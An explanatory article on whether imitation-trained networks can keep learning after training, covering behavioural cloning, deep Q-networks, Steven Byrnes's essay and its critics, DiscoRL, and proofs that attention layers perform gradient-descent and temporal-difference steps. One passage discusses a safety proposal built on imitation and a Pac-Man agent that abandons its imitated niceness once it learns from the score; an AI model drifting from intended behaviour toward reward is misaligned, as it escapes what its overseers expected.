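# Within-lifetime learning in imitation and reinforcement learning agents

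## How cloned agents and reinforcement learning agents learn, and when they stop

Imitation learning and reinforcement learning are two ways to train a program that makes a series of decisions, such as one that plays a video game, steers a car or writes text. In imitation learning, the program learns to act like someone or something recorded doing the task. In reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well.

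Engineers can also combine the two methods by recording a reinforcement learning program and training a second program to copy the recordings. If the recorded program has finished learning, the copy has a fixed skill to match, but if it is still learning, the recordings also contain its improvement, since what it does in its thousandth game depends on the first 999. Researchers disagree about whether a copy can learn to improve in the same way and keep getting better at a new game after its own training has ended. The answer matters for large language models, whose training begins with imitating text that people wrote.

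### Agents, policies and weights

An agent receives observations from an environment and answers with actions. Its policy is the rule by which it picks an action from what it has observed. Policies often deal in probabilities, so an agent at a fork may go left 70 times in 100. In reinforcement learning the environment also sends back a reward after each action, a single number. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, worked with old console games, where the observation is the picture on the screen and the reward is the change in the score. A reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it, so the agent has to look further than the next one. What it tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

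$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps from now adds 0.729 to the return.

In current systems, a neural network usually computes the policy. The network turns its input into an output through layers of multiplication and addition, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Selecting an action takes a forward pass, which is one run of the input through the layers. Changing the weights usually also takes a backward pass, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the backward pass as potentially requiring a lot of computation for large networks. Activations are the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next. The network computes new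 activations for each input, such as a new screen, but its weights stay the same until a training step changes them. A network whose weights no longer change is called frozen.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The agent that supplies the recordings is the teacher, and the network that learns from them is the clone. The recordings consist of pairs $(s_k, a_k)$: a situation the teacher was in, and the action the teacher took there. Training adjusts the clone's weights $\theta$ to make the following quantity, the negative log-likelihood, as small as possible:

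$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$$

The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the formula in this form. The term $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$ is the probability that the clone gives to the action the teacher took. The pair adds 0.105 to the sum if that probability is 0.9, and 2.303 if it is 0.1. So training raises the probability of the recorded actions and lowers that of the others, since the probabilities must add up to 1.

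The formula contains no reward. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) makes the same point about imitation learning in general, and allows the teacher to be any policy, good or bad. The teacher also need not be a person. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), it is a search procedure that orders jobs, and the clone copies its choice of each next job.

The loss is lowest when the clone chooses each action as often as the teacher did in the same situation. If the teacher went left in 70 of 100 recordings of the same fork, the best clone gives left a probability of 0.7. The teacher may have wavered throughout, or it may have gone right on its first 30 visits and left on every later one because it had learned that left was better. The clone cannot distinguish these two cases unless the recorded situation includes some of what came before.

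A better-known weakness of cloning is that the clone can meet situations missing from the recordings. A cloned driver that drifts slightly out of lane sees a view its teacher never saw, and makes a larger mistake there. In the older analyses that Foster and colleagues retrace, the number of recordings needed can grow with the square of the length of the task. They show that with the logarithmic loss above, the growth is only linear if the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the clone shares its weights across time steps and can represent the teacher's policy exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied clones that cannot represent the teacher, and found that errors can then grow with the length of the task even though a much better network of the same kind exists. One of their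 examples pairs a clone that sees only the present state with a teacher whose choices depend on the full history, as they do when the teacher is still learning.

### The deep Q-network

A reinforcement learning agent has no recorded answers to copy, so it must learn from rewards. The deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, a standard example, does this by estimating values. Its input is the last four frames of the game, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Its output is one number for each available action, with between 4 and 18 actions depending on the game. Each number, written $Q(s,a)$, estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible from then on. The policy is to take the action with the highest number. During training the agent sometimes acts at random instead, because otherwise it might never find out where the untried actions lead.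 It always acts at random at the very start, and does so one time in ten after the first million frames.

The estimates improve by comparison with slightly later estimates. Once the agent has acted, it has a reward $r$ and a new situation $s'$, and from these it can form a temporal-difference target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This is the reward actually received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target. In the simplest version, a table with one entry for every pair of situation and action, Sutton and Barto (2018), in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

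$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size.

Suppose the entry for moving left is 0.5. The agent moves left and earns a reward of 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 0.6. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, so the old estimate was too low by 1.04. With a step size of 0.1, the agent adds a tenth of this difference, and the entry becomes 0.604. If the entry for moving right in the same situation is 0.55, this one update changes the policy from preferring right to preferring left. Ten updates with the same outcome would bring the entry for moving left to about 1.18.

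A deep Q-network has no table because there are far too many possible screens to list. Instead, each training step changes weights that all situations share, to reduce the squared gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $y$. What the agent learns on one screen therefore carries over to similar screens, but it can also worsen the estimates for dissimilar ones. The network's own weights also help produce the target. As Mnih and colleagues point out, the targets therefore change while the network learns, whereas in supervised learning (which includes cloning) they are fixed before training begins.

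Two devices keep the process stable. The replay memory stores up to a million frames of the agent's recent experience, and each training step draws 32 examples from it at random. Without it, the network would train on long runs of nearly identical frames, and an agent that currently favours moving left would train mostly on the left side of the screen. *From Pixels to Actions*, Google Research's account of the later version published in *Nature* in 2015, reports that performance dropped severely without replay memory. The 2015 version also added a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the $\max$ term in the target. It copies the current weights only at intervals, so the target stays fixed between updates.

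After ten million frames of training, the 2013 agent averaged 168 points on Breakout, compared with 1.2 for random play and 31 for an expert human who had played for about two hours. On Q\*bert it averaged 1,952 points to the human's 18,900, so it still had much to learn. An agent's learning history is the full record of its observations, actions and rewards during such a run, from its first random moves to its last skilled ones.

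### A blocked corridor

Mnih and colleagues call their method model-free because it does not estimate how the game works. Model-free learning stores values or action preferences without predicting what the environment will do. Model-based learning uses a model of the environment, either given or learned, to plan or to train on simulated experience. The neuroscience review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* illustrates the difference with a maze from the psychologist Edward Tolman, in which a boulder can block the shorter paths.

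In a small version, two routes lead to some food, one of three steps and one of five. The food gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor is again 0.9. After long practice, a model-free agent has stored a value of 0.81 for starting on the short route and 0.66 for starting on the long one, so it takes the short route. Then a boulder lands in the short corridor, just before the food.

A model-based agent that runs into the boulder deletes one connection from its map and recalculates the routes. Only the five-step route still reaches the food, so the agent takes it immediately.

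The model-free agent stores a value for each step instead of a map, and each update changes only the value of the step it has just taken. When the agent pushes against the boulder, it stays where it was and gets no reward. The stored value of that step was 1, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and with a step size of 0.1 the value falls to 0.99. It takes 21 pushes before turning back has the higher value, and by then the value at the start of the maze has not changed. The lower values have to spread back along the corridor, cell by cell, before the agent sets out on the long route. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* includes the same test in its simulations, placing a barrier on a path the agent has learned and measuring whether the policy changes immediately.

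*Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) describes Dyna, a family of systems that learn by trial and error. They also learn a model of the world and use it to plan routes as it develops.

An agent can change its route without making a lasting improvement. An agent with frozen weights may well plan a route around a boulder, but if it keeps no record of the boulder, it will walk into it again the next day.

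### Training, release and what comes after

"Learning" can refer to several processes, which differ in when they happen and what they change. Learning before release is any change to the weights while the developers are still training the system. Within-lifetime learning is lasting improvement that an agent gains from its own experience while it is in use. The simplest way to get it is to keep updating the weights, as the deep Q-network does during its training run. In-context learning changes no weights. The network behaves differently because its input includes a record of earlier events. Moeini and colleagues survey in-context reinforcement learning, in which an agent's scores on a new task rise as the record of its own trials grows.

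Most famous reinforcement learning agents stop learning when training ends. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field's best-known successes, including the deep Q-network, the Go program AlphaGo and a system that steers balloons in the stratosphere. All of them had a training phase and then a separate evaluation phase "where no more learning occurs". AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo that learned by playing against itself, also normally plays with frozen weights.

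A frozen clone of a frozen reinforcement learning agent can perform nearly as well as the original, and neither improves with further play. Foster and colleagues trained agents by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking task and on the Atari game Beam Rider, recorded them, and trained clones on the recordings. The performance gap between the clones and the original agents did not grow as the tasks got longer.

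The important comparison is between a learning algorithm that is still running and a frozen copy of its behaviour. In the notation of Elelimy and colleagues, $h_t$ is everything the agent has done and observed up to time $t$. A learning rule $\sigma$ turns that history into a policy, $\pi_t = \sigma(h_t)$, which the agent uses to pick its next action. An agent frozen at time $T$ uses $\pi_T$ from then on, whatever happens to it. But the learning rule and the policies it produces together form one fixed function from histories to actions. A frozen network that gets the whole history as input might in principle compute that function, and the dispute is over whether cloning would ever produce such a network.

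### Language models as clones

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each token's list. It compares the token's query with its own key and the keys of earlier tokens, then blends their values, giving most weight to the closest matches. If a story names a dog on its first page and mentions "the dog called" three pages later, the query from "called" can match keys from the earlier passage, whose values supply the name. After the final layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token.

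The weights determine how a token becomes a query, a key and a value, and they are the same for every text. The keys and values are activations and exist only for the current text. Software usually stores them in a key-value (KV) cache so that the network need not recompute them for each new token. When a user starts a new conversation, the model has no trace of what the user explained in the last one, as *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, unless the system has written notes that it can put back into the input.

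Training on text fits the cloning formula term for term. Rohatgi and colleagues treat it as a special case of behavioural cloning in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the environment does nothing except append the token to the text. For a text $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, the loss, which *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives as the fundamental training objective of modern language models, is

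$$-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

with the preceding text $x_{<i}$ in the place of $s_k$ and the next token $x_i$ in the place of $a_k$. The teacher here is everyone who wrote the training text. The clone sees what they had written up to a given word. It does not see what they had read that morning, or the drafts they threw away. Developers then usually train the model further, often by reinforcement learning, and this post-training also changes the weights before release.

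### Two meanings of continual learning

Elelimy and colleagues use "continual learning" to mean learning that never ends, where an agent trains on all its past experience and is tested on all its future experience. Within this broad idea, researchers have pursued two quite different abilities, both called continual learning.

For a long time, most work on continual learning was about preventing forgetting. Training a network on a new task can wreck its performance on earlier ones because all tasks share the same weights, an effect called catastrophic interference. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that size and broad initial training have greatly reduced this problem, though not removed it. Part of the evidence is that language models still work after going through several very different stages of training in sequence. A related problem is loss of plasticity, where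 earlier training leaves a network less able to learn new things. Common techniques help with this too.

The name also covers building new knowledge on old. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, and may understand the earlier ones better for it. According to the essay, this is where current language models are weakest. They often pick up a new task well from their input, but there is no general method for carrying what they picked up into later work. Tests of forgetting are a poor measure of this ability, because a frozen network passes them all, since nothing can overwrite its weights. The argument about clones is over whether such a network can still build up knowledge it did not have when its training ended.

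## The argument that a frozen imitator cannot copy a learner

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued in a March 2026 online essay that no frozen clone will keep improving the way its teacher does. In his view, cloning can capture how well an agent plays at a given moment, but not the process that makes it better. Readers responded with a long thread of objections, many of which Byrnes answered.

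### What Byrnes counts as learning

His central examples are the deep Q-network, AlphaZero, and the human brain over a lifetime, which he loosely classes as model-based reinforcement learning. In all three, experience permanently changes the parameters used for later actions and predictions.

Byrnes says that "real" continual learning has three features. First, it produces knowledge (new ways of thinking about the world) as well as information (a record of what has happened in it). Second, its capacity is huge. A system can start from random weights and become an expert, with later learning built on earlier learning. Third, it can work out things that nobody has demonstrated. An Atari agent improves without an expert to copy, and people invented language, mathematics and science without anyone giving them training data.

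Byrnes deliberately sets a high bar for what counts as continual learning. He thinks that much of the discussion about language models treats it as a problem of losing track of information, which longer inputs or searchable notes would fix. He gives the example of a 15-year-old who becomes a world expert in some field by 35, and argues that no system of notes could replace those 20 years of learning.

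### A clone of a Breakout player

In his main thought experiment, a transformer trains on a recording of a deep Q-network that learns Breakout, from random weights through 1 million iterations. Engineers then freeze the transformer and let it play, always taking the move it rates as most likely to come next. Would it go on improving for another 10 million moves, until it played far better than anything in the recording? Byrnes says no, even if its input could hold all 10 million moves. His reasoning goes as follows:

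1. The Q-network's skill comes from a long run of weight changes, each computed with the weights that the earlier changes left behind.
2. Cloning ends with frozen weights, so the clone has only its activations with which to imitate any further learning.
3. Training can only pick from the functions that the clone's architecture can compute. For a transformer, these are the forward passes of all possible trained transformers.
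4. No practical forward pass reproduces a different large learning algorithm, with its own network and its own ways of updating and consulting its weights, as that algorithm runs for millions of steps.
5. Training also cannot find the right algorithm by running many candidates side by side, because even one large learning run is expensive.
6. The only practical way to get the result of millions of learning steps is therefore to carry them out, with code that changes real weights. A system that does this is running the learning algorithm, so it is no longer doing imitation learning.

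Nobody in the thread disputes the first two points, which describe the set-up. The participants disagree about what a forward pass can do and what resources a search would require.

Byrnes does not claim that imitation fails in principle. His contrast is with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program a computer could run. It keeps the programs whose output matches the data so far, and gives shorter programs more weight. If $x$ is the data, $U$ is a universal computer and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, the total weight behind $x$ is

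$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the probability that the next symbol is $a$ is $M(xa)/M(x)$. A program that is 10 bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the weight. One of the programs is the deep Q-network itself, complete with its update rule. As the recording grows, programs that predict it badly lose influence, and the predictions converge on those of the Q-network. Such an imitator would go on to improve as the Q-network does.

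No real computer can run every program, and a transformer can represent only a much smaller set. Even with unlimited recordings, it converges only on the forward pass that best approximates the Q-network. That forward pass might imitate the novice, the middling player and the expert in the recording well, but fail to imitate anything beyond them.

Training on a single run makes the clone's task unnecessarily hard, because the clone can lower its loss by memorising how play looks at each stage and gains little from finding the rule behind the change. One commenter asked about training on 10,000 Q-networks that learn thousands of games, where a shared rule would explain far more of the data. By Byrnes's argument, more recordings would bring the transformer closer to the best forward pass available to it, but would not make new forward passes available.

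### Textbooks and a sealed data centre

Byrnes applies the argument to language models with an experiment that, he notes, nobody has done. Developers would train a model on text with linear algebra and everything that depends on it removed, then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into its input. The experiment would test whether the model could answer hard questions that the books do not answer directly, and develop the subject further.

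Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not. A typical sentence in a linear algebra textbook connects concepts such as matrix, rank, determinant and eigenvector, and it means nothing to someone who knows none of them. A student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she half understands those concepts and can build on them. The frozen model has to make sense of the book within one forward pass, well enough to write a useful first token, and then do so again with the same weights for the second. Byrnes expects it to fail just as badly if its input also includes the working notes of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, two of the subject's founders.

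He supports the prediction by observing that companies at the time spent billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models did worst in unusual private code bases full of interlocking details. Both observations fit his view but are weak evidence for it. Companies would pay for training data even if models learned well from their input, because a model with the knowledge in its weights does not need the source material in its input every time.

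For his other thought experiment, Byrnes borrows the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. He imagines sealing human geniuses off from the world in a virtual environment and letting them out after the equivalent of 100 years. He expects them to emerge with new sciences and new schools of philosophy, but he expects nothing like this from language models with frozen weights, however long their inputs. He allows that future models might match the people over a single minute, because people learn very little in a minute and in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates.

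Byrnes warns readers not to conclude that language models are therefore dumb or that they cannot scale to superintelligence. He also takes no position on how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation and how much from post-training. When a commenter pointed out that the essay nevertheless speaks of language models in general, Byrnes agreed that he had been "a bit sloppy" and listed his beliefs. They include the claim that no kind of training, including reinforcement learning, can teach a system how to learn continually, which goes further than the essay's thesis. His argument does not cover systems that keep updating their weights during use, because he counts them as real learning algorithms, whether or not they work well.

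### Notes, stored context and recurrent networks

The most sustained objection came from a commenter named Alex, who pointed out that a language model does not have to do all its learning in one forward pass. It can write notes to itself, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug recurs. The argument depends on serial depth, the number of computing steps that must happen one after another. Within a forward pass, information only moves up through the layers, so the number of layers limits the serial depth. When the model writes a token and reads it back as input, a result from the top layer reaches the bottom one. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens can therefore pass through as many as a million layers in sequence.

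Byrnes answers that a model that cannot understand linear algebra from a textbook cannot understand it from its own notes either, because every forward pass starts from the same weights. He claims that no text could explain eigenvectors to such a model within one pass, because it would first have to understand matrix multiplication, and other things before that, which takes more steps than its layers allow. He argues similarly that an adult from 30,000 BC with a database of 1,000 textbooks would still need years of study before he could design a better laser scanner.

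Alex thinks a good enough text might exist for a near-future model. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, and to try another when one does not help. Alex and Byrnes therefore disagree about whether the product of long thought can be short and clear enough for a fixed network to use in one pass. Some products clearly can, such as a formula that the model only has to apply. Byrnes's argument depends on concepts that cannot, and he gives no general way to identify them. Another commenter points out that everything in the top layer has to be reduced to the choice of one token, which carries less than 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Alex accepts this description but thinks models might manage anyway.

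Alex also argued that the KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier text, can serve the same function as updated weights, since both affect what the network computes from the next token. For example, if the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear description, the early layers may hold a compact encoding of the idea at the last full stop, which the model can look up at later tokens. Byrnes replied that what layer 7 computes at one token can never reach layer 4 at a later token through the cache. The lowest layers' entries reflect hardly any context, and the richest entries are available only to layers near the top, where little processing remains. Alex agreed, and also conceded that current models are bad at forming such encodings and that training on text may not produce the circuitry for it.

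A commenter who found Byrnes convincing suggested a good reply an optimist could make. The weights could encode a way of learning, while the activations come to encode linear algebra. A deep Q-network has a similar division, since its update rule contains nothing about Breakout.

The commenter davmre attributed the problem to the transformer rather than to imitation. In one forward pass, a transformer with $D$ layers can carry out at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent, however long its input, because it processes all positions in parallel. With 100 layers that is roughly 100 updates, compared with the million iterations in the Breakout example. Training the same transformer by reinforcement learning would not raise the limit. A reinforcement learning algorithm applies the same update rule repeatedly, so davmre thought a clone with the right kind of recurrent state might learn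 the rule and keep applying it.

This objection largely succeeds. Byrnes concedes, in his comparison with Solomonoff induction, that imitation would work with a large enough set of hypotheses, and his broader claim applies to all kinds of training, not just imitation. Cloning does have one difficulty of its own, because the recordings show the teacher's actions but not the weight changes behind them.

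A recurrent network passes a state from each step to the next, so its serial depth grows as it runs. Another commenter proposed a recurrent network with a state as large as a language model's weights, trained on entire learning histories. Byrnes grants that a state of a billion numbers could in principle act as a billion weights, with each step of the network acting as a weight update. He has "a rather strong belief" that this will never happen in practice, because training would not find such a network and running it would take many orders of magnitude more compute than running the original learner. He does not argue for this in his reply.

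One commenter tried a very small version. The teacher faced a multi-armed bandit, which is like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It followed the upper confidence bound rule, which picks the machine with the highest total of average payout so far plus a bonus for being rarely tried. A small recurrent network learned to imitate the teacher over runs of 50 steps and, by the commenter's account, continued to learn successfully up to step 100. The result suggests that a frozen network can keep applying a simple learning rule for longer than its training runs lasted. It is weak evidence about copying a learner with millions of weights, because this teacher only has to store a count and an average for each machine.

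For larger systems, Byrnes proposed a test to the commenter glazgogabgolab, who had offered published experiments as counterexamples. Researchers would stop recording while the teacher was still improving, train a clone on the recording, and see whether its scores in the same game rose beyond any in the recording. Reaching good play faster than the teacher did would not be enough, because someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss and then beats it in two may have learned about the boss without learning anything about how to learn.

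Byrnes's definition of learning makes the thesis harder to test with language models. One commenter observed that ten years ago the same argument would have seemed to rule out a transformer that can do eight hours of an expert programmer's work, since this involves getting to know new code. Byrnes answered that a person who had read 2 billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. That may be true, but it lets almost any success count as a new combination of old knowledge. The linear algebra experiment avoids this problem because the developers would know what they had removed.

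### The AlphaZero exchange

Byrnes had made a similar case earlier, when discussing adversarially robust augmentation, a safety proposal by the researcher Cole Wyeth. In the proposal, a person takes advice from a slightly smarter AI under rules meant to prevent harm. The proposal assumes that AI systems that purely imitate people are probably safe. Byrnes objected that an imitation of a person would lack the person's ability to figure things out over weeks and months. Developers could add another learning method to compensate, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitation, and the reason for thinking it safe would not apply. He gave the example of a Pac-Man agent that starts as a clone of players who were nice to the ghosts, but soon stops being nice if it then learns from the score.

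Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. Byrnes asked him to apply this to AlphaZero. During training, AlphaZero picks each move with a tree search that consults a 30-million-parameter network thousands of times. It updates the network after each game, and repeats this about 50 million times. Wyeth thought that cloning AlphaZero would be easy. Byrnes agreed that a snapshot of it would be easy to clone, and proposed a claim about the training process that they could clearly disagree on.

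Suppose AlphaZero trains at chess up to an Elo rating of 2500, which is grandmaster level, and a transformer then trains on data from every stage of its progress. Could the transformer keep improving to 3500 without weight updates or self-play? By the Elo formula, a player rated 2500 can expect to score only about 3 points in 1,000 games against one rated 3500.

Wyeth first called the claim "certainly false" and said someone would have to solve continual learning before AI systems could do such things. When he realised that Byrnes was including future imitation learners, he said it would work, provided the imitator had access to the game simulator and played about as many games as AlphaZero. The writer gwern described how a language model could improve at Go by writing out boards with a value for each of the 361 points, looking ahead, and correcting the values. Byrnes had no particular objection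 to this scheme, because it also trains the model's weights on the corrected boards.

After the March essay appeared, Wyeth made a more specific proposal. An outer process of imitation would produce a system that learns during use, perhaps by changing its weights, with an update method acquired through imitation. Byrnes described this as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that matches the teacher, and agreed that it could work in principle. Wyeth agreed that in-context learning alone is probably not enough. The remaining question is whether such a search is practical.

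### A learning rule discovered by machine

In a footnote, Byrnes writes that searching over learning algorithms takes so much computation that people generally use it only to adjust a handful of settings. Even fairly ambitious searches, he says, cover only options that can be specified in about 100 bits, much less information than is in a learning algorithm's source code.

Google DeepMind's Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) had already published a much larger search in *Nature*. It followed *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a 2020 paper also led by Oh that introduced a way to discover a whole update rule, including what an agent should predict and how it should learn from the predictions.

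In the newer system, DiscoRL, the update rule is itself a neural network, the meta-network. The designers of the deep Q-network wrote the formula for its target by hand. In DiscoRL the meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs targets for the agent's policy and predictions. Some of the predictions have no meaning fixed in advance, so the search can find its own use for them. With the notation of Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, slightly simplified, each update is

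$$\theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Opt}\big(\theta_t,\; U_\eta(\tau_t, m_t)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's weights, $\tau_t$ is its recent experience and predictions, $m_t$ is what the rule has carried over from earlier updates, and $\eta$ is the weights of the meta-network. $\mathrm{Opt}$ is an ordinary optimiser that makes the change.

The meta-network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. A large population of agents then uses it, each in its own environment. The researchers estimate the agents' performance and calculate how a small change in each part of $\eta$ would have affected it, tracing the effect back through the agents' updates. They adjust $\eta$ accordingly and repeat. Each adjustment improves the whole rule a little, so the researchers do not need a separate training run for each candidate rule.

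The first rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games and worked on two sets of environments not used in its discovery. The second, Disco103, came from 103 environments, and the researchers tested both rules on three further games. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks, and that it improved as they used more varied environments for discovery. Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, reports that agents in the search had lifetimes of 20 million to 200 million steps, and that discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's TPU cores, or about 123,000 core-hours.

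Results were weaker at smaller scale. Gaspard trained agents for 4 million steps on six tasks, and Disco103 beat a deep Q-network on only two. At Breakout it averaged 1.5 points to the Q-network's 9.2. The agents received the console's memory as input instead of the picture, and were much smaller than the ones used for discovery. Gaspard also ran a new, small search with 16 randomly generated games and about 616 GPU-hours. The resulting rule beat an untrained one on all 26 test games but trailed the deep Q-network on most of them, including all six designed by people.

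This work refutes the suggestion that searches over learning algorithms must stay small. It also counts against Byrnes's broader claim that no training can teach a system how to learn, at least if learning an update rule qualifies. It does not show that a clone can learn how to learn, because the meta-network trained on the agents' rewards and had no teacher to imitate. A frozen network also doesn't do all the learning in DiscoRL, because the agent's weights keep changing after the rule's weights are frozen.

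One of Luo's experiments, which used a ball-catching game, shows that much of the agent's performance depends on its changing weights. Luo froze the rule's internal memory after 400 updates but let the weights keep changing. The agent finished with a score of 0.951, compared with 0.974 when the memory stayed active. When Luo wiped the memory after every update, the agent still reached 0.790.

A meta-network like this one could serve as the family of learning algorithms in Wyeth's proposal. Researchers would adjust $\eta$ until a new agent's progress matched a teacher's learning history. If that worked, imitation would have recovered a learning algorithm from recordings, but the new agent would still need to change its weights to learn.

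### Which parts of the thesis Byrnes argues for

The thesis combines several claims, some better supported than others. Byrnes and his critics agree that a frozen network can copy a learner's skill at one moment. Foster and colleagues, for example, trained such clones from reinforcement learning agents.

Byrnes argues that a transformer cannot copy a large learner's update rule because a forward pass cannot compute that rule. He offers no proof and accepts that a transformer can imitate a few updates. The bandit example suggests that a recurrent network can copy a simple rule.

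His best argument is that a frozen imitator cannot keep up the imitation for millions of steps, because a single forward pass has too few layers for so many consecutive updates. This argument does not address chains of thought, which the essay covers in a footnote stating that 10,000 forward passes would not change anything. He defends the footnote's claim only in the comments, where his argument rests on his prediction about the linear algebra experiment. He acknowledges that the limit on layers does not apply to recurrent networks.

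His answer to the recurrent network depends entirely on how much compute the imitation would take, and his claims about this are mostly assertion. His footnote is about searches much smaller than the one Oh and colleagues carried out, and he doesn't estimate how much more compute an imitated weight update would take than a real one.

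## Mathematical results on what a fixed network can compute and what cloning can teach it

Byrnes and his critics argued mostly from intuition about what a forward pass can do. Researchers have proved some of the relevant facts, though usually for simpler networks and much simpler learners than a deep Q-network. Their results are of three kinds. An existence result shows that some setting of the weights would make a network perform a task. A learnability result shows that training would find such a setting. A resource result gives the number of layers, tokens or recordings required. The distinction matters because a network might be able to represent a learning algorithm that cloning would never teach it.

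### A gradient step in one attention layer

Gradient descent, the basic method for training networks, calculates how the error changes with each weight and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that a single attention layer can do this for a small model that exists only in the layer's activations. They used linear attention, which omits the softmax. The softmax turns the matches between a query and the keys into positive attention weights that add up to 1.

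Suppose the small model is $y = wx$, with $w$ starting at 0. The data are the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the task is to predict $y$ at $x = 3$. Averaged over the two points, the gradient of half the squared error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-2)\cdot 1 + (0-4)\cdot 2\big] = -5$$

With a step size of 0.1, one step of gradient descent moves $w$ from 0 to 0.5, and the prediction becomes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

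The attention layer receives three tokens: (1, 2), (2, 4) and the query (3, 0), with a zero where the answer belongs. Its weights make every token's key and query equal to its $x$, and its value equal to $-y$. For the query token, the layer multiplies 3 by the $x$ of each data point, multiplies the result by that point's value, and adds up. It then scales the sum by the step size divided by the number of points:

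$$\tfrac{0.1}{2}\big[(3\cdot 1)(-2) + (3\cdot 2)(-4)\big] = 0.05 \times (-30) = -1.5$$

The layer adds this to the zero in the query token. The network's output step flips the sign, so the prediction is again 1.5.

Instead of storing $w = 0.5$, the network uses the same operation to subtract the updated model's prediction from each data point's target, leaving (1, 1.5) and (2, 3). A second identical layer takes the next gradient step on these remaining targets. It adds −1.125 to the query token, giving a prediction of 2.625, the same as two steps of ordinary gradient descent.

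This construction proves that weights implementing gradient descent exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested experimentally whether training finds them. They trained a single linear layer on a stream of random regression tasks, each with its own hidden rule, and scored only the prediction for the query. The trained weights matched the constructed ones up to a rescaling. When the inputs were larger than those used in training, the layer's errors grew just as those of gradient descent did. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for data of this type, the weights with the lowest possible training loss carry out one step of gradient descent, though training may not reach those weights.

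Von Oswald and colleagues also applied their trained layer repeatedly, although they had trained it for only a single step. With full-size updates, its predictions soon diverged, as did those of gradient descent. When each update was scaled down to 75 per cent, the loss of both fell steadily over 50 repetitions. A learned update rule can therefore keep working for many more steps than it was trained for, at least in this very simple case and with the updates scaled by hand.

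The small learner inside the layer fits a linear function of the inputs, or of features that ordinary network layers have computed from them. It does not adjust weights deep inside another network, whereas deep Q-network training does so at every update.

### Temporal-difference learning in a forward pass

An attention layer can also perform a temporal-difference update. Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a transformer in which every layer does this. Their transformer estimates the returns of a fixed policy (policy evaluation) but, unlike a deep Q-network, does not choose actions.

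The input has one column for each recorded step. The column holds a list of numbers $\phi_j$ that describes the state, the discounted description of the next state, and the reward. If $w_l$ is the implicit weight vector after $l$ layers, starting from zero, the next layer produces

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n}\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\big(R_{j+1} + \gamma\, w_l^{\top}\phi_{j+1} - w_l^{\top}\phi_j\big)\,\phi_j$$

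where $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracket is the gap between the target and the old estimate. Each layer thus performs one update on all $n$ recorded steps at once. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also constructed weights for three other evaluation methods.

To find out whether training can produce such weights, they trained a three-layer network on 4,000 randomly generated chains of states. Every weight could change freely, and the training objective was to estimate values accurately by any method. Averaged over 30 runs, the weights settled close to the temporal-difference construction, but only if the tasks were varied enough. The method did not appear when the dynamics or the state descriptions stayed the same from task to task. The accompanying theory covers a single layer. It shows that training on average never leaves a certain set of weights, including those of the construction, once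 it has entered that set, but it does not show that training enters it.
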